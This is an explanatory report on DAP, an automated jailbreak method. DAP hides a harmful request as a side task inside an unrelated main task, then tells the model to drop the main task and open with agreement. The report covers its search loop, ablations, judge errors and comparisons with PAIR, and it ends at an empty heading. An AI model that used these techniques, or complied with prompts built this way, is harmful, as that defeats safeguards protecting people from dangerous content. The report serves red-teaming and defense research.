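# Distraction-based Adversarial Prompts (DAP): an automated jailbreak method and what its tests showed

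## What DAP is and the research it came from

Distraction-based Adversarial Prompts (DAP) is an automated method for finding prompts that make a safety-trained chat model answer requests it should refuse. Each prompt places the harmful request as a side task inside a complex, unrelated main task, then tells the model to drop the main task and answer only the side task. A second language model writes these prompts, is given a score for how often each one worked, and writes new ones. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Distract Large Language Models for Automatic Jailbreak Attack*, presented the method as a way to expose these failures so that developers can repair them.

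### Terms

Developers usually train a chat model on human preferences before releasing it. People compare answers, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. One aim is to make the model refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets such a model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. The survey *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (2024) uses the word more broadly, for any technique that circumvents a model's safety mechanisms. That includes attacks that change the model's text-generation settings, whereas DAP uses only the input.

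DAP is a black-box attack, meaning that the attacker sees only the text of the model's replies, as any customer of a commercial chatbot does. In a white-box attack, the attacker also has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would shift the probability of a given output. Developers and researchers run both kinds of attack to find a model's failures and train them away, a practice called red teaming. Red teaming and misuse can use the same search procedure, but they differ in what people do with the prompts it finds.

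A DAP run involves three models. The target model is the chat model under attack. The attacker model is a language model that generates candidate prompts. The judge model is given a harmful request and the target model's reply, and classifies the attack as a success or a failure. An attack succeeds only if the reply addresses the request and contains harmful content, so a reply that only does the unrelated main task is a failure even if the target model never refused.

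The attacker model writes templates, which are reusable prompts with an empty slot for any request. Researchers can therefore test one template on a whole list of requests. The attack success rate is the share of requests for which the judge reports a success. Top-1 is the success rate of the single best template. Top-5 is the share of requests for which at least one of the five best templates succeeds. Suppose the best template works on 30 of 50 requests, and at least one of the next four works on 6 of the remaining 20. Top-1 is then 60% and Top-5 is 72%. Top-5 allows up to five tries per request, so Top-1 is the fairer figure to compare with a method that gets only one.

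The target models were Vicuna-13B, an open model with comparatively weak safeguards; Meta's Llama-2-7B-chat; and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Xiao and colleagues tested two releases of GPT-3.5, and tested Llama-2 both with and without its official safety system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's message. In this report, "Llama-2" alone means the version without the system prompt, and "GPT-3.5" alone means the June 2023 release, which the paper calls ChatGPT.

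### Jailbreak methods in early 2024

The best-known jailbreaks at the time were prompts that people wrote by hand and shared online, such as "Do Anything Now". They were readable and often worked on more than one model. But *TASTLE* (2024), the first version of the DAP paper, points out that each one took human ingenuity to write. Writing prompts this way does not scale to systematic testing.

Automated methods had other drawbacks. GCG, a white-box method, uses gradients to find text to append to the request, so its search can't run on a model whose weights are secret. PAIR, a black-box method, has one language model refine a prompt against another, but each prompt is specific to one request, so the work grows with the number of requests. GPTFuzzer, also black-box, produces reusable templates, but it starts from 77 that people had already written.

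Xiao and colleagues wanted a search that needed no access to model weights, produced templates for any request, and started from only a few examples. DeepInception, a hand-designed template from 2023, already hid requests in layers of fiction, but Xiao and colleagues believe they were the first to use distraction as the principle for generating jailbreaks automatically.

### The arithmetic experiments behind the idea

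The principle came from work on school arithmetic. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, measured how much one irrelevant sentence lowers a model's accuracy on problems it can otherwise solve. They started from GSM8K, a standard collection of grade-school word problems, and chose 100 that at least one of their prompting methods got right. The set was easy by design. Sixty of the problems take two steps of reasoning, and none takes more than seven. They then added one sentence to each problem without changing its answer. In one example, a girl needs tickets for three fairground rides, and the added sentence gives the distance her neighbor rides to the bus station every day.

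Shi and colleagues varied whether the sentence stayed on the problem's topic, whether it named a stranger or a relative or neighbor of someone in the problem, and whether its number was similar in size to the others or very different. The combinations produced GSM-IC, a benchmark of 58,052 problems, from which the researchers drew 4,000 for their tests.

Most of those tests used code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 family. With chain-of-thought prompting, where the prompt contains a worked example and the model writes out its steps, the model solved 95.0% of the base problems but only 72.4% of the versions with an extra sentence. With least-to-most prompting, which has the model first break a problem into smaller questions, accuracy fell somewhat less, from 94.0% to 77.5%. Shi and colleagues also used a stricter measure, the share of base problems that a method solved no matter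 which extra sentence they added. With plain prompts and one answer per problem, the best method scored 18% on this measure and chain-of-thought prompting scored 6%.

Chain-of-thought accuracy on the altered problems rose from 72.4% to 88.1% when the researchers sampled twenty answers and took the most common one, and to 77.8% when they instead told the model it could ignore irrelevant information. DAP's memory reframing also tells the model to disregard part of the prompt, although Xiao and colleagues derived that step from a different line of research.

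DAP is based on an analogy with the work of Shi and colleagues. If one irrelevant sentence makes a model worse at arithmetic, an elaborate irrelevant task might make it worse at refusing. That is a big leap, because GSM-IC measures whether a model reaches the right number and includes no harmful requests. One of its results even points the other way. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model solved 80.7% of the problems when the extra sentence was off-topic but only 63.1% when it was on-topic, yet DAP surrounds the request with an unrelated task. A whole competing task is presumably more distracting than a single sentence, so the analogy may still hold. The arithmetic results explain where the idea came from, but they do little to show that it works on refusals.

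### Distraction in newer models

GSM-IC used one distracting sentence per problem, and the models tested on it are now several generations old. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built GSM-DC, a benchmark that lets experimenters control the amount of distraction. Each problem begins as a graph whose points are quantities and whose links show how to compute one quantity from others. One path through the graph leads to the answer. The researchers add points off this path, and software turns the whole graph into a word problem. They can therefore change the number of irrelevant quantities without changing the correct solution, and a program can check every step a model writes.

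Yang and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and Grok-3-Beta, on problems of two to five steps with one to fifteen distractors, using 100 problems for each combination. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta got every step right 43% of the time with one distractor and 19% of the time with fifteen. GPT-4.1 fell from 26% to 2%. This measure is harsh because a single wrong equation fails the whole problem. GPT-4.1's 26% with only one distractor also suggests that much of the difficulty has little to do with distraction. Accuracy on the final answer stayed relatively high, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the strict answer format the models picked up from the worked examples in the prompt.

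The same experiments suggest that distraction does more harm on longer problems. Yang and colleagues describe the error rate as growing roughly like m^δ, where m is the number of distractors and δ measures sensitivity to them. For Grok-3-Beta, they give a δ of about 0.11 on two-step problems and 0.49 on five-step ones. The second value is hard to reconcile with their own accuracy figures, because a rise in errors from 57% to 81% over a fifteenfold increase in distractors implies a δ of about 0.13. They may well be right about the direction of the effect, but its size is doubtful.

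Training can reduce the weakness a good deal. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on problems without distractors, and it got every step right in 35.9% of problems with them. When they trained it on heavily distracting problems instead, it got every step right in 78.0%, and it did no worse on problems without distractors. The benefit was smaller on problems longer than any in the training set, where the model scored 13.2% without distractor training and 18.6% with it.

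Results from 2026 are mixed, but the better models cope well with at least some kinds of distraction. In *QMFOL*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added up to twenty irrelevant rules to logic problems. Accuracy still fell as the number rose, though Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.4-High were more robust than the rest. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested models with downloadable weights, and most stayed stable with 32 irrelevant rules. Two of them, phi-4-reasoning-plus and qwen3.5-9b, made no errors even with 128, whereas deepseek-r1:14b dropped to 65% accuracy with 64. Neither size nor training for step-by-step reasoning reliably predicted which models would stay accurate. On math word problems in *DAGGER* (2026), reasoning models did much better than standard ones, but distractors still lowered their accuracy by 14 to 20 percentage points.

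The comparison closest to DAP comes from Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, because their eleven datasets include tests of alignment as well as of reasoning and tool use. Averaged over all eleven, Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 77.8 on clean inputs, 70.8 when a random document accompanied the question, and 48.0 when the distractor was a passage that a language model had written to resemble the question. This is the pattern of GSM-IC again, with related text doing most of the damage. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the same model went from 94.0 to 90.0 with random documents and to 60.5 with the resembling passages. (Lee and colleagues attribute the fall to 60.5 to random distractors in their discussion, but their results table lists it under the resembling kind.)

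Unrelated text could still lower scores on questions that probe for a survival instinct. With an irrelevant chat history, Gemini-2.5-Pro fell from 84.4 to 53.7. DeepSeek-R1 kept a perfect score when the distractor was a random document but fell to 90.6 with the chat history. So irrelevant context can affect more than arithmetic in at least some models. This gives the analogy behind DAP a little support that it lacked in 2024, although answering a questionnaire about survival is very different from refusing a harmful request.

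### Publication, names and disclosure

Xiao and colleagues at the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics and the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen posted the first version of their paper as a preprint in March 2024. They called the method Tastle, and some papers, including the survey *JailbreakZoo* (2024), cite it under that name. They revised the preprint in September 2024, and the final paper appeared that November at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing, in Miami. By then they had renamed the method DAP, short for "Distraction based Adversarial Prompts". The variant "Distraction-based Attack Prompts" refers to the same method, but the paper doesn't use it.

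The authors told Meta and OpenAI about their findings before publication, and warned that DAP "may not work anymore" as a result. The warning is an inference from the disclosure, and it applies more naturally to OpenAI, which runs its models on its own servers and can change them or add filters around them. Meta had released the weights of Llama-2, and any changes it made later would not alter copies people had already downloaded. The authors describe the general design of the method openly, but share the full instructions for the attacker model only with authorized researchers.

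## Concealment and memory reframing

Xiao and colleagues build a DAP template from two parts, concealment to keep the target model from refusing and memory reframing to get a useful answer.

### Concealment

Concealment means making the harmful request a side task within the main one, so that the main task distracts the target model from recognizing and refusing the request. Xiao and colleagues told the attacker model to write such prompts without role-play, because role-play jailbreaks were already known to work and they wanted to study a different mechanism. They still allowed fiction, and the main task in one of their illustrations draws on the story of the Trojan Horse, so their tests don't fully separate distraction from fictional framing.

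When a prompt conceals a request as a side task, a model that accepts the whole prompt does both tasks and tends to blend them. For example, if the main task is to write the minutes of an imaginary council meeting and the side task is to convert a recipe to metric units, the reply might have a councillor mention flour without giving any usable quantities. Xiao and colleagues found that concealed requests often produced unrealistic or meaningless stories like this instead of answers. Such replies are useless to an attacker. They are also hard to score, because the judge has to decide whether a passage in a story counts as an answer.

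### Memory reframing and the opening of the reply

Memory reframing is the instruction to drop the main task. To give this instruction, the template asks the target model to begin its reply by agreeing to help and announcing the switch to the side task. In the harmless example, the model would first write that it was leaving the council meeting and then convert the recipe.

The opening matters because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, including the model's own. After an announcement that the side task comes next, the side task is the natural continuation. The model therefore has to focus on the main task as the reply begins, then leave it almost immediately.

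Xiao and colleagues explain the effect by "over-confidence", a term they take from research on machine translation and summarization. The word usually describes a model that is too sure of its answers, but here it means that a model relies too heavily on nearby words and neglects the wider context. The announcement is close to the answer and the main task is far back, so the announcement has more influence on it. They didn't test this directly, for instance by varying the distance between the two.

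In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) had already attributed the success of compliant openings to a different cause, which they call "competing objectives". Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. An instruction to begin with an agreeable phrase looks harmless, and training penalizes refusals of harmless instructions, so the model writes the phrase. Refusals rarely follow such phrases in the model's training text, so the model is then unlikely to refuse.

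One test used 32 requests adapted from red teaming at OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% of them when the prompt asked for a compliant opening, 6% when it asked for a plain greeting, and 3% with no attack. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the figures were 28%, 3% and 3%, while Claude v1.3 gave no harmful answers in any condition. The sample is small (22% is seven requests), but the content of the opening seems to matter on OpenAI's models. Over-confidence in nearby text doesn't predict that on its own, because a greeting is just as close to the rest of the reply as an agreement is. The two explanations are compatible, though, since a model could rely on nearby text and also have learned that refusals seldom follow agreement.

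A third possible explanation is that safety training mainly changes how a model begins its reply, so a different beginning avoids most of the training's effect. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-chat, one of DAP's targets, and 96.1% of its replies began with one of two stock refusals. The base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers started its replies with a refusal, that rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. When they instead started safety-trained models' replies with the first tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%.

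Qi and colleagues could write the opening of the model's reply themselves, but a DAP attacker can only ask for one, and the target model may refuse. Concealment may therefore help by getting the model to agree to that opening, a role that has little to do with the rest of the answer.

Later work supports the idea that first words matter, at least in small reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) forced two such models to begin their reasoning with a single safety-related token. The share of harmful questions that got harmful answers fell from 37.4% to 4.5% in one model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the other. They also trained an artificial token to promote safe behavior. Placed just before the reply, it cut the first model's rate to 2.2%. With a token trained the same way for the start of the prompt, the rate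 was 41.9%, slightly higher than with no token. This is roughly what we would expect from over-confidence, though the start of a reply may be special for reasons other than closeness.

Refusal may depend less on the opening of the response in models that reason first. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports experiments on four open reasoning models, which show that the content of the reasoning affects whether a model refuses. But *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes safety training in current models as mainly affecting the first few tokens, and proposes training them to assess a request at more length before deciding.

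### Distractor prompts before DAP

Wei and colleagues also tested a hand-written prompt that mixed a harmful request with several unrelated writing tasks. It produced harmful answers to 44% of the requests on GPT-4, 47% on Claude v1.3 and 25% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Distraction was therefore a known jailbreak technique the year before DAP appeared, and Xiao and colleagues claim only to be the first to generate such prompts automatically.

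The earlier work offers another reason why distractors succeed. Wei and colleagues classify them as "mismatched generalization", which means that a model's general training covers many kinds of input that its safety training does not. A model may be able to handle an odd bundle of tasks without having learned to refuse one of them, so distractors could succeed even if the model overlooks nothing. If this explanation is right, safety training on such bundles should fix the problem, however absorbing the unrelated tasks are. If the cause is a real limit on attention, such training might help less.

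In another version, Wei and colleagues gave the model one unrelated task and then withdrew it. Success was lower, at 19% on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and zero on Claude v1.3. Memory reframing also withdraws the unrelated task, but these results are weak evidence against its use in DAP because the prompt had fewer distractions than the first one and didn't ask for a compliant opening.

A later paper, *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025), sorts jailbreak techniques into seven families to help with detection, and the two parts of DAP fall into different ones. Distractors belong to a family based on overloading the model's attention, while compliant openings and instructions to ignore earlier context belong to one based on conflicting goals. In the paper's red-teaming exercise, 48 people attacked a small Italian-English model. Attacks succeeded in 13.1% of conversations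 that used the overload family, 11.9% of those that used goal conflict, and 6.4% of those that used no technique. Most conversations combined several techniques, so these rates don't isolate the effect of each one.

### Removing each part in turn

To see what concealment and memory reframing each contribute, Xiao and colleagues removed one at a time (an ablation) and searched for new templates each time. The attacker model normally sees a few example templates, but these contain both components, so it could have copied the one that was supposed to be missing. The researchers therefore withheld the examples. Only GPT-4 could write usable templates without them, so it replaced Vicuna, the usual attacker model. These changes made the full method much weaker, lowering its Top-1 rate on Llama-2 from 70% in the main experiment to 34%.

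| Version | Llama-2, Top-1 | Llama-2, Top-5 | GPT-3.5, Top-1 | GPT-3.5, Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 34% | 60% | 34% | 44% |
| Without concealment | 2% | 4% | 34% | 40% |
| Without memory reframing | 36% | 50% | 8% | 12% |

Xiao and colleagues correctly conclude that good results across models require both concealment and memory reframing. Which part mattered more depended on the model. In Top-1, concealment was essential on Llama-2 and memory reframing made almost no difference, while on GPT-3.5 memory reframing was very important and concealment made no difference.

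Distraction alone doesn't explain this pattern, because GPT-3.5 answered just as many requests when the attacker model had no instructions to conceal anything. If an absorbing main task stopped models from refusing, removing it should have reduced success on both targets. The competing objectives explanation fits this result better. The version without concealment still asked for a compliant opening, and its 34% success rate on GPT-3.5 is not far from the 28% that Wei and colleagues got from GPT-3.5 Turbo with a compliant opening alone, although they used different requests and an earlier release.

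The GPT-3.5 results suggest that memory reframing mostly offset the drop caused by concealment. Templates with concealment but no reframing reached 8%. Adding reframing raised the rate to 34%, the same as without concealment. In Top-5, the full method was ahead by four points, or two requests.

Llama-2 may behave differently because it won't begin a compliant reply while a harmful request is visible, which would fit the stock refusals that Qi and colleagues counted. Concealment would then get the reply started, and Llama-2 might turn to the side task without being told to drop the main one. This is a guess that the published results can't confirm, because Xiao and colleagues report only success rates for the ablation, and refusals and blended replies both count as failures. When the success rate on GPT-3.5 fell to 8%, the model may have been refusing or writing useless stories.

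The templates for the version "without memory reframing" left out only the announcement of the switch, and still asked the target model to begin with a short expression of willingness. The comparison therefore measures what the announcement adds. It doesn't show how DAP would perform without any compliant opening, so it can't establish whether over-confidence or competing objectives explains the effect. On GPT-3.5, an expression of willingness alone wasn't enough when the request was part of a larger task.

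The sample was also small. With 50 requests, the difference between 34% and 36% is a single request. The ablation table gives one figure per condition with no measure of spread. For other versions of the search, Xiao and colleagues report a spread as large as 13.9 points in Top-1. The drops to 2% and 8% are probably too big to be chance, but the fall from 60% to 50% in Llama-2's Top-5 rate could easily be noise.

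### Whether the model loses sight of the request

Xiao and colleagues offer one case as direct evidence of distraction. They scored the importance of each word in a prompt for a model and tracked the most sensitive word of a harmful request. With DAP, that word's score fell from 1.0 to 0.27 and its rank fell from 1st to 19th.

They describe these scores as attention, but the scores are not the attention weights that a model computes when it reads a prompt. The scoring method, described in *PromptRobust* (2023), uses gradients to measure how much each word influences the model's error on a chosen output. It then rescales the scores so that the highest-scoring word in the text gets 1 and the lowest gets 0. This makes the fall in the sensitive word's score hard to interpret. A DAP prompt has far more words than a bare request, so more words can outrank the sensitive one. If an added word has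 a very large gradient, the rescaling lowers the sensitive word's score even when its own gradient stays the same.

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) made a much better measurement in *Attention Slipping*, using the real attention weights. They added up the attention on the harmful request just before the model writes its first token, then divided this by the attention the request would get without the jailbreak text. They call this ratio the attention rate. At a rate of 0.3, the request gets 30% of the attention it would get alone.

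The tests covered four open models, each with seven to nine billion parameters, on 100 harmful requests. One of the attacks was GCG, which searches for better tokens while keeping the length of its added text fixed. On Gemma2-9B, the median attention rate fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3 during the search. Added length can't explain that drop, since the length didn't change. The other three models showed the same pattern.

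AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts, and many-shot jailbreaking, which relies on a long series of examples, don't produce such a clear progression from failure to success. For these attacks, Hu and colleagues took finished jailbreaks and replaced varying amounts of the added text, from none to all of it, with a meaningless placeholder. As they restored more of the original text, the attack success rate rose and the model's attention to the request fell.

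This shows that lost attention and jailbreaks go together across quite different attacks, although DAP was not among them. It doesn't show that lost attention causes the jailbreak, because restoring the text also restores its meaning, including any instructions or examples in it. The same words could draw attention and also cause the model to comply through a different mechanism.

Hu and colleagues also built a defense, Attention Sharpening, which comes closer to a causal test because it changes attention directly. It keeps the total attention on the prompt the same but concentrates it on the tokens that already receive the most. On a set of jailbreaks that had all succeeded before, the defense cut the average success rate to 51%, with rates of 28% on Gemma2-9B and 75% on Mistral-7B. It also made ordinary answers slightly worse, lowering their average win rate against a reference model from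 83.2% to 80.7%.

Sharpening doesn't necessarily move attention toward the harmful request. Hu and colleagues give two reasons why it might work. Attention may concentrate on the request, so that the model recognizes it and refuses, or on the surrounding text, so that the model misses the request and never answers it. In the second case, the attack fails because attention to the request has fallen even further, whereas the causal explanation requires it to rise. Another possibility is that sharpening simply disturbs prompts that were finely tuned to the unmodified model. SmoothLLM, a defense that makes random changes to the prompt, cut success further, to 29%, although it did much more harm to ordinary answers. A more decisive experiment would raise attention on the request alone and count refusals separately from off-topic replies.

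Zhao, Fu and colleagues found in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (October 2025) that an internal signal linked to refusal weakens as a reasoning model spends longer on harmless, unrelated reasoning. Adding the signal artificially in Qwen3-14B cut the share of harmless requests that the model answered from 94% to 1%, which is good evidence that the signal is a cause of refusal. The model's attention to the harmful request also declined as the reasoning grew longer. When the researchers disabled some of the attention heads (the components that direct attention within the model) where this decline was clearest, the refusal signal weakened more than when they disabled the same number of heads at random.

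Disabling attention heads gives stronger evidence for a causal link than a correlation between attention and success. But disabling a head removes everything it does, so the effect may not come from its attention to the request. The distracting material was also the model's own reasoning, whereas in DAP it is part of the prompt. The finding makes the distraction explanation more plausible, but it was not tested on DAP.

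Other measurements suggest that a failure to notice harm can't explain all jailbreaks. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured separate signals for recognizing harm and for refusing in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Successful "Do Anything Now" prompts left the harm signal intact and suppressed the refusal signal. PAIR prompts suppressed the harm signal while the refusal signal stayed active, which makes their success a little puzzling. A third attack, which disguises requests as computer code, suppressed both. With the first two attacks, both signals returned strongly while the model was writing its harmful answer, but it kept writing.

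*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) reports a related failure in poorly aligned reasoning models. A score that predicts refusal stayed high through most of the reasoning, then dropped just before the answer. Yang, Yu and colleagues report the drop at the start of the reasoning in some of the same models, so its position may depend on how researchers measure it.

The harm and refusal signals that Chua and colleagues measured could be used to test fairly directly whether DAP works by distraction. If the main task keeps the target model from detecting the request, the harm signal should be weak before the reply begins. If the harm signal is strong and only the refusal signal is weak, distraction is probably the wrong explanation, and the compliant opening is a more likely one.

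## How DAP searches for templates, and how this differs from PAIR

DAP finds its templates by trial and error, using the judge's scores to guide the attacker model.

### The search loop

The attacker model starts with instructions that describe concealment and memory reframing, along with a few example templates. After it writes a new template, the program puts each of 50 requests into the template's slot and sends the results to the target model as separate prompts. The template's score is the share of replies that the judge counts as successes, so 20 successes give a score of 40%. The program adds the template and its score to the attacker model's conversation so the next attempt can build on them. The attacker model never receives the replies, so its conversation doesn't show whether the 30 failures in this example were refusals or useless stories.

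Each attempt is called an iteration, and a series of iterations in one conversation is a stream. Several streams run in parallel from the same starting instructions. The round ends when all the streams have finished, and the best templates from any stream become the examples for the next round. Adding streams broadens the search, while adding iterations gives each stream more attempts to refine its templates.

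To choose the number of streams and iterations, Xiao and colleagues ran 50 streams of 16 iterations and estimated the results of smaller searches by drawing random samples from that run. Success rates rose sharply until the number of streams or iterations reached four to six, then rose much more slowly. Adding streams also made results more consistent between searches, but adding iterations did not. The researchers settled on 10 streams of 5 iterations, which produces 50 templates. Testing each template on 50 requests takes 2,500 queries to the target model.

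The main experiments ran only one round to save computation, so they never used the best templates to seed a new round. On Llama-2, much of the success also came from the starting examples. The better of the two already succeeded on 66% of the requests, and the search raised the Top-1 rate only to 70%, a difference of two requests. The search helped far more on GPT-3.5, raising the rate from 38% for the better example to 66.7%. It could also improve on weaker examples when it ran for three rounds. With one such set, the best example scored 40% on Llama-2 and 22% on GPT-3.5, and the search reached 67.3% and 56.0%.

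The search picks the best of 50 templates based on the same 50 requests used to calculate the reported score. Some of any gain therefore comes from favoring templates that happen to suit those requests.

The choice of attacker model made a large difference against GPT-3.5 but almost none against Llama-2. With GPT-3.5 as the target, the Top-1 rate was 66.7% when Vicuna was the attacker and 44.0% when GPT-3.5 was. With Llama-2 as the target, the rates were 70.0% for Vicuna and 70.7% for GPT-3.5. Xiao and colleagues suggest that Vicuna's weaker safeguards make it more likely to write jailbreaks, but that doesn't explain why the two attackers did about equally well against Llama-2.

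### The judge

The search favors templates that the judge scores highly, so its results depend heavily on the judge. DAP's judge is a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, a fairly small language model suited to classification. Unlike GPTFuzzer's judge, it takes both the request and the reply as input, so it can check whether a sinister passage in a story answers the request. This matters because DAP's concealment tends to produce such stories.

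Xiao and colleagues hand-labeled 1,400 request-reply pairs from their preliminary experiments. They trained the judge on 1,000 of these plus 7,700 examples from the GPTFuzzer project, and kept 200 for the final test. On those 200 pairs, their judge was 98.0% accurate, compared with 69.5% for GPT-4, 62.0% for GPTFuzzer's judge and 61.0% for GPT-3.5.

The test favors DAP's judge because the test pairs came from the same experiments as 1,000 of the judge's training examples. GPTFuzzer's judge had a similar advantage when *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested it on the paper's own data, where it scored 96.2% and GPT-4 scored 92.0%. GPT-4 scored much lower on the DAP pairs, which suggests that those pairs were harder or were labeled by a different standard, although the two teams also gave GPT-4 different instructions, which could explain some of the gap.

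Accuracy is a poor measure of a judge here because most of the attacks failed. The published error rates imply that the 200 pairs contained 53 successful attacks and 147 failures, so a judge that labeled every attack a failure would have been 73.5% accurate, better than GPT-4. False successes are the bigger problem for a search. GPTFuzzer's judge labeled about 29 of the 53 successes and 52 of the 147 failures as successful, so nearly two-thirds of the successes it reported were wrong.

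### Searching with a different judge

Xiao and colleagues then ran the search with other judges and used their own judge to rescore the resulting templates.

| Judge during search | Judge for final score | Llama-2, Top-1 | Llama-2, Top-5 | GPT-3.5, Top-1 | GPT-3.5, Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAP's | DAP's | 70.0% | 87.3% | 66.7% | 77.3% |
| GPTFuzzer's | GPTFuzzer's | 82.0% | 92.7% | 91.3% | 94.7% |
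| GPTFuzzer's | DAP's | 55.3% | 72.6% | 22.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 89.3% | 100.0% | 79.3% | 98.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | DAP's | 54.0% | 88.0% | 42.0% | 72.0% |

With GPTFuzzer's judge, DAP appeared to reach a Top-1 rate of 91.3% on GPT-3.5, well above the 66.7% in the main experiment. When DAP's judge rescored the same templates, the rate was 22.6%. Xiao and colleagues attribute the gap to false positives.

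The judge's ordinary error rate can't account for a gap this large. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the success rate that an imperfect judge will report on average:

reported rate = (share of real successes accepted × true rate) + (share of failures accepted × (1 − true rate))

If the true rate was 22.6%, the error rates from the 200-pair test predict a reported rate of about 40%. To report 91.3%, the judge must have accepted at least 89% of the failed replies, compared with 35% in the test. The search had found templates whose failed replies the judge was especially likely to accept as successes. This calculation assumes that DAP's judge was right, but modest errors by that judge could not explain such a large gap.

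The faulty judge also led to worse templates. When scored by DAP's judge, a search guided by GPTFuzzer's judge reached 22.6% on GPT-3.5, compared with 66.7% for one guided by DAP's own judge. The gap was smaller in the Top-5 results. On Llama-2, the search guided by GPT-3.5 matched the original, at 88.0% against 87.3%. So an unreliable judge may still rank some good templates near the top, even if it can't identify the best one.

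The same problem could affect DAP's main results, since one judge both guided the search and produced the final scores. The judge's 2.0% false positive rate was measured on preliminary replies, and the rate may be higher for templates selected because this judge scored them highly. Xiao and colleagues don't report scores from another judge for those templates. The inflation is probably much smaller than with GPTFuzzer's judge, but its size is unknown.

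Automated judges have remained a problem since then. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges often did little better than chance on replies to jailbreaks. People labeled only replies that another automated judge had marked as harmful, which left out most easy refusals. The judges therefore look worse than they would on all replies, but the replies in the sample are the ones that determine an attack's reported success. The study also followed several attacks as they progressed and found that human ratings of harm stayed largely flat.

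Judges can also err in the other direction, by missing harmful answers. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight judges label the same 900 replies, and the share labelled compliant ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. Three of the judges, small models with eight or nine billion parameters, tended to label harmful answers as evasive, especially those written as fiction. One of these three found no compliant answers among replies from a second target, yet it agreed with the reference judge on 78.0% of the replies because most were plain refusals. In a DAP search, such a judge would presumably give good templates low scores.

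### How PAIR works

PAIR, described in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023), runs a separate search for each request. The attacker model first receives the request and a general strategy, which may be role-play, a logical argument or an appeal to authority. It writes a prompt, the target model replies, and a judge scores whether the attack worked. If it failed, the attacker model gets the prompt, the reply and the score, writes a short assessment of what to change, and tries again. The search stops at the first success.

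Chao and colleagues normally ran 30 streams of three attempts each, a limit of 90 queries per request. Most successes came on the first or second attempt in a stream. Performance fell in streams of more than 50 attempts because the attacker model began to repeat itself. PAIR's search is thus even broader and shallower than DAP's, possibly because a stream adds little after the first few attempts.

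PAIR's attacker model receives the request and the target model's refusal, so it can adapt the wording to both. DAP's attacker model receives neither, so its templates have to work without tailoring, but anyone can put a new request into a finished template without running the search again.

PAIR and DAP also use different kinds of prompt. PAIR succeeded on 88 requests against Vicuna, 82 of them through role-play, whereas Xiao and colleagues told DAP's attacker model to avoid role-play. Comparing the two methods therefore tests the kind of prompt as well as the search.

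Judge errors are a risk for both DAP and PAIR. PAIR's algorithm returns the judge's score to the attacker model after each failure, although *A Coin Flip for Safety* classes PAIR as independent of judge feedback. PAIR also stops as soon as the judge classifies an attempt as successful, so a single false positive ends the search with a prompt that doesn't work. Chao and colleagues therefore chose Llama Guard as their main judge. In their test, it wrongly accepted only 7% of failed jailbreaks but missed 47% of successful ones.

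### Comparing the cost

Xiao and colleagues put PAIR's cost at about 20 queries per request. DAP needs 2,500 queries for the search and then one per request if it uses only the best template. For n requests, the totals are:

- DAP: 2,500 + n
- PAIR: about 20n

The two methods use the same number of queries at about 132 requests (19n = 2,500). For the 50 requests in the main experiment, PAIR uses 1,000 queries and DAP uses 2,550. For the 470 other requests in AdvBench, the collection from which those 50 came, DAP would need 2,970 queries and PAIR about 9,400. If DAP tries up to five templates per request, its total for the 470 rises to at most 4,850, and the two methods use the same number of queries at 167 requests instead.

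The figure of 20 is approximate, and it probably understates how many queries PAIR needs. On the same 50 requests, Chao and colleagues report averages of 15.6 queries for GPT-3.5, 16.6 for GPT-4 and 33.8 for Llama-2 with its system prompt. These averages cover only the requests on which PAIR succeeded, and a failed request uses every query allowed. If the limit was 90 queries and PAIR failed on 40% of requests, as it did on GPT-3.5, the average over all requests would be about 45, and DAP would start to use fewer queries than PAIR at around 57 requests.

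These sums cover queries to the target model and don't account for differences in success rates. A method that uses fewer queries may also jailbreak fewer requests, and the method with the higher success rate varies by target.

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a success rate based on many tries per request measures something different from a rate based on one. If each try had an independent 1% chance of success, 90 tries would succeed at least once about 60% of the time. PAIR's tries aren't independent, but it gets up to 90 of them per request, while DAP's Top-1 rate allows a single try with a template found in an earlier search. This difference doesn't make either method clearly better, because PAIR suits someone with a few requests to test and DAP suits someone with hundreds.

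### GPTFuzzer and GCG

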